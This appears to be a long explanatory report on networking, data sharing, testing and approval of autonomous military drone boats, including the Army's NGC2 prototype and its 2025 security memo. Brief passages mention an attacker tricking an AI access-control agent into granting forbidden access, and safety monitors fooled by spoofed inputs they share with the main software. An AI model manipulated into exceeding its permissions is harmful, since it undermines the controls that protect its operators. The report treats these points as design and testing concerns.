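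Designers can make units, time of sighting and confidence compulsory, and have the receiver reject a report that lacks any of them instead of filling in a default. They can also translate a sample of reports into the new format and back, then compare the results with the originals. This reveals dropped fields but not unit errors that both translators make in the same way, so the real systems also have to be tested together. At CWIX, NATO's yearly interoperability exercise, participants ran more than 30,000 tests in June 2026. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) reports that some of the problems could only have been found by connecting systems from dozens of nations.

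### Warnings that never reach the ally

Labels can also keep a report from someone who needs it. When analysts combine the unclassified sighting with a secret satellite image, the combined report normally takes the stricter of the two labels. If the image is marked "no foreign nationals", the ally's boat receives nothing, even though the drone's sighting alone would have been enough to warn it. A release officer also has a personal reason to be strict, because a leak may end the officer's career, while nobody may ever trace a collision to a withheld warning.

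Air University's *Converging Allies and Partner Data into the DAF Data Fabric* summarises an estimate by a writer named Dobre that over-classification and outdated sharing rules delay vital communications by 24 to 48 hours. This is one writer's figure and should be treated as rough. Data arriving even 24 hours late would be useless to the patrol, since a ship doing 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in that time.

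The best remedy is to label each item separately. The command system can keep the drone's sighting as its own releasable record and attach the satellite match as a second, secret one. A gateway can then send the sighting automatically, which cuts the trip from 13 minutes to about one. Somebody still has to decide that the sighting reveals nothing secret by itself, but they can do that once for all such reports, before the patrol sails.

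Separate labels help only if both countries interpret them the same way. The United States has no exact equivalent of NATO Restricted, the level below Confidential. Marking a Restricted report at the next US level up keeps it from people who are allowed to read it, and marking it at the next level down exposes it to people who aren't.

The American inspector general found that the Pentagon still shared secrets with allies over many separate networks, mostly one for each partnership, instead of a single network that limits what each partner sees. The inspector general concluded that the technology was ahead of the rules. The Pentagon approved a common method for assessing the risk of such networks in March 2025 and agreed to write the missing labelling policy.

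### One sensor that looks like three

The same sighting reaches the ally's boat from the shore station, the patrol's command system and the ally's own command system. Each sends its own track, a running estimate of what the ship is and where it is, but all three tracks are based on the same photograph.

The drone's position estimate has a standard deviation of 300 metres. If the boat treats the tracks as independent, it combines them by the usual rule

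1/σ² = 1/300² + 1/300² + 1/300²,

which gives σ = 300/√3, or about 173 metres. The true figure is still 300. The same thing happens to the ship's type. Starting from even odds, the drone's 80 percent confidence means odds of 4 to 1 that this is a supply ship. Three independent sightings would multiply to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

It gets worse if the systems send their combined tracks back to one another. If each of the three adds the other two tracks to its own, every system has counted the photograph three times after one exchange and nine times after two:

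| Times counted | Stated position error | Stated odds | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 300 m | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 173 m | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 9 | 100 m | 262,144 to 1 | 99.9996% |

Nobody has looked at the ship again. A rule requiring two independent sources before a boat follows a ship would still appear to be met, even if the drone was wrong. The mistake also becomes harder to correct. A new sighting with the same 300-metre error should get half the weight in the average position, but after two exchanges it would get only a tenth.

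Engineers call this data incest. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking software Stone Soup, demonstrates a simpler version in which data from one of two sensors reaches the final system by two routes. Removing the extra route solves the problem, but in combat the system may need that route if the other fails.

A better solution is to give each original observation a unique number. The boat then counts reports with the same number only once, however they arrive. The gateway that removes the sensor's name has to leave this number in place, which is safe enough if the number is random and reveals nothing about the sensor. But a system that merges many observations into one track would have to pass on a growing list of numbers, and older formats may have no room for it.

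Without such a list, the boat can use a cautious method called covariance intersection. It gives the three tracks weights that add up to one:

1/σ² = w₁/300² + w₂/300² + w₃/300².

The result is 300 metres whatever the weights, so repeated reports add no false precision. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* explains that the method suits networks where nobody can track what the estimates have in common. Clark and Campbell, in *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters*, extended it to several targets at once. The drawback is that three independent sightings would also give 300 metres instead of 173, but the patrol can easily accept searching a somewhat larger area. The method cannot help if the drone understated its error.

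### When the gateway becomes the bottleneck

All traffic between two networks may have to pass through one gateway. The system in CMRE's exercise handled several thousand messages a minute. A release officer who spent one minute on each message would need 50 hours to clear 3,000, so people can review only the exceptions.

Automatic gateways can also delay messages when traffic is heavy. If messages arrive at random and inspection times vary, the average delay is about 1/(μ − λ) seconds, where μ is the number of messages the gateway can inspect each second and λ is the number it receives. For a gateway that can inspect 10 messages a second, the delay is half a second when 8 arrive each second and two seconds when 9.5 do. At 12 a second the queue keeps growing, and after an hour a new message would wait 12 minutes. An enemy could cause this backlog by sending out decoys for the drones to report.

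The gateway should therefore send collision warnings first and discard superseded reports, since the ally needs only each ship's latest position. A second gateway adds capacity and removes a single point of failure, but someone has to keep its rules identical to the first one's. Carrying data by hand is a slower alternative. In June 2025 DISA, the agency that runs much of the Pentagon's network, announced approval to use a gateway to move software from unclassified to classified systems, a task that had often required staff to burn CDs (DISA, 2025).

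### Checking every request

A gateway protects the border of a network, but an intruder who gets past it may find that the systems inside trust one another. Zero trust, as DoD OIG defines it in another audit, means trusting no user or device automatically, whether inside or outside the network.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* divides access control among three components. When the ally's boat requests a track, an enforcement point holds the request. A policy engine decides whether to allow it, based on who is asking, the condition of their device and the rules for that data. A policy administrator then opens the connection or refuses it. The ally does not need a separate account if the two countries agree to recognise each other's identity systems.

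*Agentic-ZTA* (2026) models a coalition with two nations' battlefield networks, a headquarters, a partner and a shared data exchange. A gateway in each zone sends every request to an AI agent for a decision. The agent could weigh more circumstances than fixed rules can. But NIST warns that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker isn't permitted to do, so fixed rules should still limit what the agent can grant.

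All of this depends on reaching the policy engine. NIST acknowledges that systems cannot connect to each other without the administrator's permission, and that losing the administrator could stop an entire organisation from working. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), which uses drones as its example, points out that NIST's guide assumes, without saying so, that devices stay in constant contact with the systems that assess them. A jammed boat loses that contact, and if it refuses every request it can't check, the enemy can use a jammer to stop the patrol's boats from sharing data even over a mesh that still works.

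Each boat can instead carry its own small policy engine, with a copy of the rules and with permits that expire automatically, like the credentials in the patrol's radio mesh. A captured boat might keep its access until its permit expired, but designers can limit the damage by restricting what other boats accept from a sender they cannot check. They might still accept a collision warning but refuse a new entry on the target list. On the podcast Zero Trusts Given, a Dr. Taylor from Special Operations Command argued that commanders at the front must be able to adapt such rules themselves. That is reasonable if the boat records each change and the new rule expires with the mission, because an emergency exception can otherwise stay open for months.

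The Pentagon is applying zero trust to office networks first. A 2022 defence law required it to plan for weapon systems as well, but the department's information technology office listed them as a future emphasis, without a date (DoW CIO, 2025). The office set a target of fiscal year 2027 for ordinary IT and a notional 2030 for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Guidance for operational technology, published in November 2025, contains 105 activities and outcomes, 84 of them in the minimum target, according to MeriTalk. Biometric Update reports that the Navy is writing standards that would also cover autonomous craft. Those standards will need to specify what a boat may still accept, and from whom, when it cannot reach the server that checks identities.

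## Testing under the conditions of combat

The patrol's fallbacks, radios, signed orders and data checks can each pass separate tests and still fail when an enemy attacks several of them at once. Testers cannot try every case, because weather, terrain, traffic, threats and teammates could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). They therefore begin with cheap methods that cover many cases roughly, then use expensive ones to test a few cases accurately.

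### Six stages of a campaign

A campaign for the hypothetical patrol might run in this order:

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software boats run a million missions | Rare combinations that break the decision rules | Anything the programmers left out |
| Laboratory | Real radios and computers run inside a simulated mission | How much jamming a radio withstands; whether decisions come in time | Effects of waves, distance and rolling antennas |
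| Open-air jamming | Boats sail while a jammer transmits | Whether links and fallbacks work at sea | Jammers that the test range does not own |
| Security team | Specialists try to take over a boat | Ways in that the designers missed | Whether other ways exist |
| Combined attack | Jamming, false positions and intrusion happen together | Defences that undermine one another | Combinations nobody tried |
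| Ordinary users | A fleet crew runs a whole patrol | Whether people can use the system under pressure | Rare failures |

Simulations can cover many cases because they can run faster than real time, but their results are only as reliable as their models. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. Engineers then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard as a safeguard, and the pilots switched it off because of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the engineers in simulation. The simulation had evidently not accounted for what a person on board would tolerate.

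In the laboratory, engineers run the patrol's software on the boat's own computer and feed it a simulated mission in real time, which exposes correct decisions that come too late. They test radios in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, so that they can jam the link without disturbing anyone outside, raising the jamming one decibel at a time until the link fails. But the chamber has no sea surface to reflect radio waves. In the earlier jamming example, those reflections meant the link had to recover 28 dB instead of 22, so a radio that only just passes in the chamber could fail at sea. Chamber and field tests both take time. The EA-37B, a US jamming aircraft, had 25 weeks of ground and chamber testing and 40 weeks of flight testing, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

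A security team, often called a red team, should start with a boat in its possession, because the enemy may capture one. If four specialists spend three weeks on it and cannot forge an order, the designers know that forgery is hard for people of that skill in that time, but not that it is impossible.

Combined attacks matter because one defence can weaken another. Suppose jamming cuts the satellite link and the boats fall back on their mesh, where they accept collision warnings from senders they cannot verify with the shore. A red team could use the captured boat to flood the mesh with false warnings and scatter the patrol, even if the radios had passed their jamming test and the software had passed its security test. Testers can make such trials affordable by mixing real boats with people in simulators and computer-generated craft, so that six real boats might face forty simulated enemies.

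Realistic conditions matter more than size in trials with ordinary users. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E and the Air Force's operational testers watched the F-15EX fighter in a large exercise, and both decided not to use the data because the conditions were too unrealistic.

Testers should expect to repeat earlier stages. The Department of Defense advises running large batches of simulations to find the conditions in which a system neither easily succeeds nor certainly fails, then using the expensive live tests to examine those conditions. If a live result contradicts the simulation, engineers correct the model and rerun the batch.

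### The Alaska trials of June 2025

Over four days in late June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, jammed attack drones on a range near Fort Wainwright, Alaska. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) is a firsthand report on the trials, which were part of Artemis, a project to find cheap, long-range drones that can hit targets despite jamming and spoofing. Congress had provided about $16 million, and DIU put four companies under contract within seven months.

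Two of the companies came to Alaska. AV, formerly AeroVironment, brought Red Dragon, which takes off from a rail and navigates without depending on satellites. Dragoon brought Sender, which takes off vertically. The other two, both Ukrainian, were flying their drones at home. One had already met its contract's test requirements, and a Russian attack had destroyed the other's factory.

On the second day, Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill. Sender flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. Neither drone performed well under electronic attack, although by the end both had achieved impacts and were getting closer to their targets. Trent Emeneker, who leads several autonomy projects at DIU, told Albon it was too early to say why they had underperformed, because jamming and software bugs interact in complicated ways. He was blunter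 about American industry, saying the country did not have what it would need for a war tomorrow.

The public account doesn't include the number of attempts or hits, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. But a drone built to fly without GPS still had trouble, which shows that a design feature can't replace a trial. To separate the effect of jamming from other causes, engineers would have to fly the same route with the jammer off. If the drone missed again, they should check the software first.

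The trials also support failing early, because the drones were prototypes that improved within days and no armed service had yet agreed to buy them. A company that meets its contract's requirements still receives a "success memo", which lets a military office move quickly to a production contract. That office should find out how much jamming the requirements included.

Radios have had similarly mixed results. The official who led an evaluation of drone radios in Alaska said some technology was successful, some promising and some not ready, according to Defense Daily's *Electronic Warfare Testing Demonstrating Warfighters Need Options For Drone Communications*. He concluded that troops need several options, which fits the earlier argument for combining links that an enemy has to jam in different ways.

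### The drone-boat collision

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to show off the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water, as videos obtained by Reuters show. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water and was rescued.

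A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. This seems to mean that programs failed to work together, not that a radio was jammed or overloaded, although the account doesn't rule out a lost message. After the accidents, DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. Nobody has publicly shown that this software caused either accident, and L3Harris says it stands behind the product's safety.

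The Navy's Starlink problems that year, including the August outage that left boats adrift, were separate from the accidents. A second satellite service could have kept those boats working but probably would not have prevented the collision. The accidents have more ordinary remedies: an onboard sensor that makes a boat avoid stationary objects, an order to stop every craft nearby when one stalls, and a rule that crews disconnect the engine before a tow.

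Good records let investigators tell the causes apart. If the station's log contains a stop order and the boat's log doesn't, the link lost it. If the boat logged the order and kept going, the fault is in its software or machinery. If neither log has the order, investigators should talk to the operators.

The collision also shows that a successful demonstration may prove little. In April the Navy's drone-boat office had publicly called a demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's boats "a major step forward". By the time of the accidents, the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea. The company was building dozens of boats a month, so any flaw that the tests exposed would already have been in many of them.

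### Why realistic tests are scarce

In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Those shares are close to the average of the previous nine years, so the staff cuts of May 2025 cannot be the main explanation for the inadequate testing. In 10 of its 28 reports on how systems performed, the office had too little data for a full assessment. The reasons included unrealistic conditions, safety restrictions, networks that cyber testers were not allowed to touch, and test versions that differed from what troops would receive.

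Much of the difficulty is a lack of equipment. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, calls for more emitters, and more kinds of them, to imitate an enemy's radars, GPS jammers and data-link jammers in realistic numbers. It also calls for mobile receivers that record which signals were in the air during a test. Without that record, engineers have to guess whether jamming caused a drone to fail.

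DOT&E found the F-15 fighter's electronic-warfare system effective in the environment where testers tried it. More importantly for a buyer, test-range limitations "common to all electromagnetic warfare assessments" left its full capability in modern combat unknown, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'*.

Test ranges are also short of space and spectrum. A jammer strong enough to test a patrol can disturb aircraft and phones well beyond the range, so testers need permission to jam particular frequencies at particular hours. Modern weapons also reach beyond the airspace that the ranges control, and extending it means negotiating with the civil aviation authority. For uncrewed systems, DOT&E wants permanent test environments where several craft can operate safely together, with their own spectrum and instruments. The patrol, with its 26 craft, mesh and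 satellite service, would need such an environment.

Simulation cannot yet fill these gaps. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated, and rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them.

There are also too few people to play the enemy in cyberspace, and DOT&E asks for more trained testers and red teams. The specialities it lacks include AI-based attack and defence, and systems that exchange vital mission data by radio. The patrol would need both. Yet testers cover cyber attack more often than any other threat except bombs and bullets, and they test less often against attacks on the radio spectrum.

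Some gaps come from how a test is run rather than from equipment. In 2024 the Air Force's testers departed from the agreed plan for DCAPES, a deployment-planning system, and collected only surveys from an unrepresentative sample of users, so DOT&E could not evaluate the system. The Air Force still approved full deployment that December.

### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a system that fails 5 percent of the time,

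0.95^60 ≈ 0.046.

It would therefore get through sixty trials cleanly less than once in twenty attempts. Testers who see sixty clean trials can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent, and they can claim no more than that. To reach the same confidence about any other rate, they need

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

trials, rounded up. As a shortcut, that is about three divided by the rate. If they allow one failure, they need over half as many again:

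| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Each figure applies to a single condition. The patrol's testers might want results for six: clear air, a jammed satellite link, a jammed mesh, jammed GPS, false GPS and a combined attack. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate in all six takes 1,794 trials. At two trials a day, testing would take almost two and a half years, during which the engineers would replace the recognition model nearly thirty times.

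Three hundred clean trials, fifty in each condition, support a claimed failure rate of about 1 percent only for that mixture of conditions. For any one condition, they rule out only failure rates above 5.8 percent. The 5.8 percent figure is the relevant one because the enemy will pick the condition in which the patrol does worst. One outing with twenty boats also does not count as twenty trials, because the boats share software and face the same jammer, so if one fails, the others may well fail too.

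Tests that concentrate on difficult conditions are the best way to find a system's limits, but the system will fail more often in them than on an ordinary mission. Testers should report these results separately from those gathered under ordinary conditions.

Careful planning can save many trials when the aim is to find faults rather than estimate a rate. Six kinds of attack, each on or off, make 64 combinations, but six well-chosen runs can cover all four on-off settings of every pair. These runs would expose any fault that two attacks together reliably cause, but they could miss one that needs three particular attacks or appears only one time in ten. DOT&E recommends this general approach, called design of experiments, for making the most of scarce test resources.

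Measuring the jamming level at which a radio fails also reveals more than counting passes. If a radio must withstand 22 dB of jamming and fails at 30 to 32 dB in each of ten runs, engineers have good reason to trust it against that type of jammer. A radio that failed at 23 dB each time would also have ten passes, but with a margin of only 1 dB.

The acceptable failure rate should depend on the job. A rate of 5 percent might be tolerable for photographing ships, but even 1 percent could be far too high for choosing targets. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 2,995 trials without a failure. No test range will run that many at sea, so assurance against rare, serious failures has to come mostly from simulation, code analysis and strict limits on what the system may do.

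### What survives a software update

Engineers cannot repeat every trial after every update, so they have to work out which old results the change could affect. For the patrol, a first estimate might be:

| Update | Old evidence that mostly survives | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New display at the shore station | Jamming and navigation trials | Trials with operators |
| Retrained recognition model | Radio trials | Stored pictures, decoys, timing on the boat's computer, a few live runs |
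| New radio software | Recognition tests | Chamber and open-air jamming, then all 26 craft together |
| New fallback rules | Radio and recognition tests | Every lost-link case in simulation, the likeliest ones at sea |

The table assumes that changing one part of the software doesn't affect the others. The Department of Defense recommends separating safety-critical code from the rest to make this true, so that minor changes need only minor tests. But separated code can still interact through a shared processor. A larger recognition model may use so much of the boat's processor that collision avoidance reacts half a second late, even though its own code is unchanged. The table therefore includes a timing test for a new model.

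A short repeat test can catch a large breakage but will often miss a small one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an update has introduced a serious flaw. If the flaw would make one mission in five fail under jamming, ten clean trials reduce that chance to 1.2 percent. If it would make one mission in fifty fail, the same ten trials reduce the chance only to 8.3 percent.

Engineers can record what the radios and cameras receive during a jamming trial and replay it to test each new version of the software at almost no cost. This works well for recognition but less well for steering, because once the new software turns left where the old one turned right, the recording no longer matches what the boat's sensors would receive.

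In wartime even this may be too slow. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the CNAS audience that AI updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years". He suggested training people within combat units to test them, since not everything can go back to a central facility "in the heat of war". These testers could replay recordings and run a short jamming check at the pier, but almost no unit could find a planted backdoor.

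The Department of Defense also wants testing to continue after delivery, with red teams attacking systems in service, because many of the worst failures are too rare to appear in earlier tests. Another method is an onboard monitor that steps in when the main software is about to do something unsafe. The department accepts weaker evidence about the main software if testers have validated the monitor. This is sensible as long as the monitor and the main software do not share inputs. If a monitor keeps a boat out of foreign waters by checking its GPS position, a false signal will give the monitor and the navigation software the same wrong position, so testers should spoof both together.

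### Proposals for faster testing

Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme does not have to build its own. Wallin wants operators and testers involved early and the measures of success revised as the design develops. He also thinks that safety rules written for crewed aircraft and ships should change, because losing an uncrewed craft costs money but usually kills no one. This could ease one of the restrictions that DOT&E complains of. But people still work close to uncrewed boats, as the captain who ended up in the water did.

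His second report, *Lessons in Learning* (CNAS, 2025), deals with failures that appear only when autonomous systems meet. In its fictional example, two attack drones from different makers approach the same vehicle. One identifies an enemy tank and the other a friendly troop carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents them from checking with anyone else. Wallin proposes adding standards for behaviour, such as how machines keep out of each other's way, to the existing standards for exchanging messages. The California collision strengthens his case, because the boats came from two companies and testing each one separately might never have revealed the danger.

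GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025. It wants testers to help write each programme's acquisition strategy, tests to be repeated as the design changes, and users to give feedback throughout. It also wants testers to have access to the contractor's "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the product. Officials from nearly half of the programmes it reviewed had not asked testers for advice on the strategy. In some cases the Air Force then had to negotiate for an extra year to get data and models from the contractor. Air Force officials also admitted that developers had traditionally not received test findings until a report was signed, so they kept working on designs with known faults. Fixing these problems would save time without cutting any tests.

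The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for agreements with users on regular feedback, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure, but also to reduce test oversight. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess the order.

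Even if the Pentagon adopted all of this, testing would still miss some failures. A digital twin models the Pentagon's own boat, but simulating the enemy's jammer requires intelligence that may be missing or old. Users will report a frozen screen but can't report a stolen key they don't know about. Frequent small tests also do little to expose a failure that happens once in a thousand missions.

If engineers adjust the patrol's radios after every trial against the same three jammers, the radios will get better at resisting those three, but later successes will be less and less useful for predicting how they would handle a fourth. Developers of machine-learning models avoid this problem by keeping some test data away from the people who train the model. If range staff have a jammer to spare, they could likewise keep it hidden from the designers and use it only in the final trials.

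## Approving the system and each later update

After testing, someone must decide whether the hypothetical patrol's boats may connect to a military network. In the United States, an official approves this by signing an authorization to operate (ATO), which covers security risks such as intrusion, leaks and tampering. The navy separately judges whether the boats can find ships and keep their links under jamming, so a patrol could hold a valid ATO and still be ineffective in combat.

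### Who signs, and on what evidence

The system's owner rates how much harm a breach would do, then chooses matching security measures from a standard catalogue and installs them. An independent assessor checks the result. Guidance that the U.S. Army (2025) issued in January requires the assessor to review the weaknesses found in the software and the proposed corrections. If nobody can assess the software, the owner may request an exception but must explain the cost and the effect on the mission.

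The authorizing official then weighs the assessor's findings and the owner's plan for fixing what remains. Under rules that the U.S. Army (2025) issued that July, the official cannot delegate the decision. A representative may run the daily process and give advice, but cannot accept a risk. The official also cannot accept risk beyond the firewall of their own part of the network. The patrol's official could therefore accept the risk that a captured boat will reveal the search area, but not the risk that the enemy might use the boat to get into an ally's command system. Whoever is responsible for that connection has to accept the second risk.

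A full authorization usually lasts up to three years. A less satisfied official can set conditions with deadlines, allow a short period of testing on a restricted network, or refuse. A fixed rule can also require refusal. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, set out such a rule in *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (2025) for Army financial systems that fail cyber audit inspections. A navy could write an equally plain rule for boats, such as refusing authorization to any craft that obeys an unsigned order.

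A system can also inherit an authorization that an official signed for something larger. In September 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) excused the National Guard's local secret networks from the normal ATO requirements and let them inherit an existing Army-wide ATO. The Army said the new equipment would "outpace administrative work" on individual approvals, and so openly admitted that delivery was running ahead of approval. The Guard kept its outside cyber security monitoring, and repeating the review for dozens of near-identical networks would probably have added little, but the policy is safe only if the local networks really are alike.

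### Approving the process instead of each release

A three-year ATO for the patrol would cover about 36 monthly recognition models, and the official would have seen evidence about only one. A significant change is supposed to prompt a new review, but somebody has to decide which changes are significant, and busy programme staff have a strong incentive to call them minor.

Under continuous authorization, the official approves the way a team builds and monitors its software. A developer submits new code to a pipeline, a chain of automatic tools that look for known flaws, check where each component came from and run the team's tests. If the code passes, it goes into service without another signature, and monitoring software tracks how it behaves. Pentagon guidance from 2022 set three conditions: constant monitoring of the main security measures, staff who can respond to an attack as it happens,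 and an approved method of building software.

By April 2026 the Army had four platforms with this kind of approval. Garciga described the results in Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). One pipeline went from handling two development projects at a time to 23, and its latest delivery took about a week instead of the usual 30 to 45 days. Another released software for cyber defence every day with little human review. The arrangement replaces an 80-page document that officials used to assemble for each system.

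Faster delivery can improve security. If an enemy already knows about a flaw, a repair that arrives in seven days instead of 37 leaves the boats exposed for about 80 percent less time. But Garciga was promoting the policy, and his figures cover speed, not how many flawed releases the pipelines let through. An official would need to know that before trusting a pipeline. A shared pipeline also concentrates risk, because an intruder who controls it could tamper with all 23 projects.

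Continuous authorization relies on monitoring, and nobody can monitor a boat on the patrol while its communications are jammed. The approval therefore has to state how long a boat may operate unmonitored, and the boat has to keep a log that engineers can read when it returns.

### The American changes of 2025

The Pentagon moved towards this model in several steps during 2025. In March, Hegseth made the software acquisition pathway the preferred route for buying all software in weapon systems, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). The pathway is built around frequent small releases. He also made two flexible types of purchase its default. That spring the department's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, launched the Software Fast Track, which aims to replace much of the usual security review with suppliers' lists of components, outside assessments and automated analysis.

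In September the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as the successor to the framework behind ordinary ATOs. Its five phases run from design to operations, and it relies on automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of earlier approvals. Hegseth's acquisition strategy, organised around speed of delivery, followed in November.

The September change suits software that is updated monthly, but its value depends on what the automatic tools check and whether anyone can stop a release that passes those checks. Both were already in question for an Army network that month.

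### NGC2 and the September memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to put the Army's battlefield data on one network. It has four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (servers and other computers), data, and applications. The applications include tools for planning, electronic warfare, and drone operations.

On July 18, 2025, the Army announced a $99.6 million, 11-month contract for a team led by Anduril to deliver a Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype to the 4th Infantry Division (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). A battalion had already tried an experimental version in March. Anduril said it had the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. The division first used the prototype in live fire in mid-September, when soldiers fired 26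 howitzer missions (Heininger, *‘It’s about lethal formations’*, 2025). Anduril reported that soldiers using the prototype were firing "digitally in seconds" while a crew with the old system struggled with delays.

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and the authorizing official for the prototype, had signed a memo about it on September 5, seven weeks into the contract. He wrote that the system had to be treated as "very high risk", because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, set out his reasons:

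- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that had not been through an Army security assessment.
- One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 flaws each that still needed assessment.

Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The missing log may be the worst item on the list. Repairing a code flaw stops intruders from exploiting it, but without a log the Army could never show that nobody had misused the data before the repair.

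The memo became public at the start of October. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said the concerns had been dealt with during normal development. Palantir, a partner in the project, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That is consistent with Chiulli's code findings, which concerned outside applications. Garciga, Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that the programme had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

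Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, gave the most specific account of the repair. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, he said the company had "turned on all of the features that Lattice already had" and that the initial prototype had not included them. Lattice is Anduril's core software. This would explain how access controls and logging could be added so quickly. It also suggests the team could have had them running from the first day with little effort.

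The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to how Chiulli had raised the problem. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, and he wanted such concerns settled in conversation. That may well be quicker, but it leaves no written record for an auditor or for an official at another base who is asked to accept the same ATO.

### What the Army had done by the time it declared NGC2 ready

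The 4th Infantry Division tried new versions at roughly monthly exercises. According to GAO, Army evaluators found that the links in one exercise, held in January and February 2026, were resilient and effective but had not been "stressed to the fullest capacity". Later events would examine how the data layer and the cloud worked together under simulated DDIL conditions. Evaluators also still had to review the system's vulnerabilities and build a profile of how well it would survive new threats.

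The largest test was Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that about 8,900 people took part. On July 29, the last day, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough", while Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized".

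The public record of the open items looks like this:

| Open item | Known progress by July 29, 2026 | Still missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| User access and logging | Anduril said it had switched the controls on; soldiers had a redesigned log-in | An independent retest |
| Outside applications | Scans and reviews before entry; monitoring software isolated one suspect application | How many applications failed, and what was wrong with the suspect one |
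| Links under full load | A division used them against an opposing force | Results by level of load or jamming |
| Data layer under simulated DDIL | Soldiers worked through real connection failures | A result for the planned test |
| Vulnerability review | Army Cyber Command assessed defences alongside the exercises | The findings |

The security work had advanced. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that teams continuously scanned more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, and that the Army excluded companies that could not meet its requirements. The isolated application is also encouraging, because a year earlier nobody could see what users were doing.

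The links are less reassuring. Soldiers told reporters about overheating hardware and "semi-frequent connectivity issues", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Losing a connection in the heat is a kind of unplanned DDIL test, but unless engineers recorded which data arrived late or went missing, it provides little evidence of what would happen when an enemy cuts the link to the cloud during an attack.

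GAO published its report three weeks after the announcement. The Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found no detailed schedule of which units would receive the system in which year and no estimate of its lifetime cost. Fully equipping one division costs over $1 billion. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but said it already had a schedule through 2032 and was validating a cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. Neither recommendation concerns security or jamming, so following them would not close the gaps in the table.

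Fielding went ahead in parts. III Armored Corps began to receive the transport and infrastructure layers in September 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which covers the Pacific, was to get all four layers, beginning with software. Its commander wanted to finish by the end of fiscal 2027 but said the pace depended on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The official in charge of buying the system has acknowledged that later units may have less time to learn it than the first two divisions had.

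### What each side can take from NGC2

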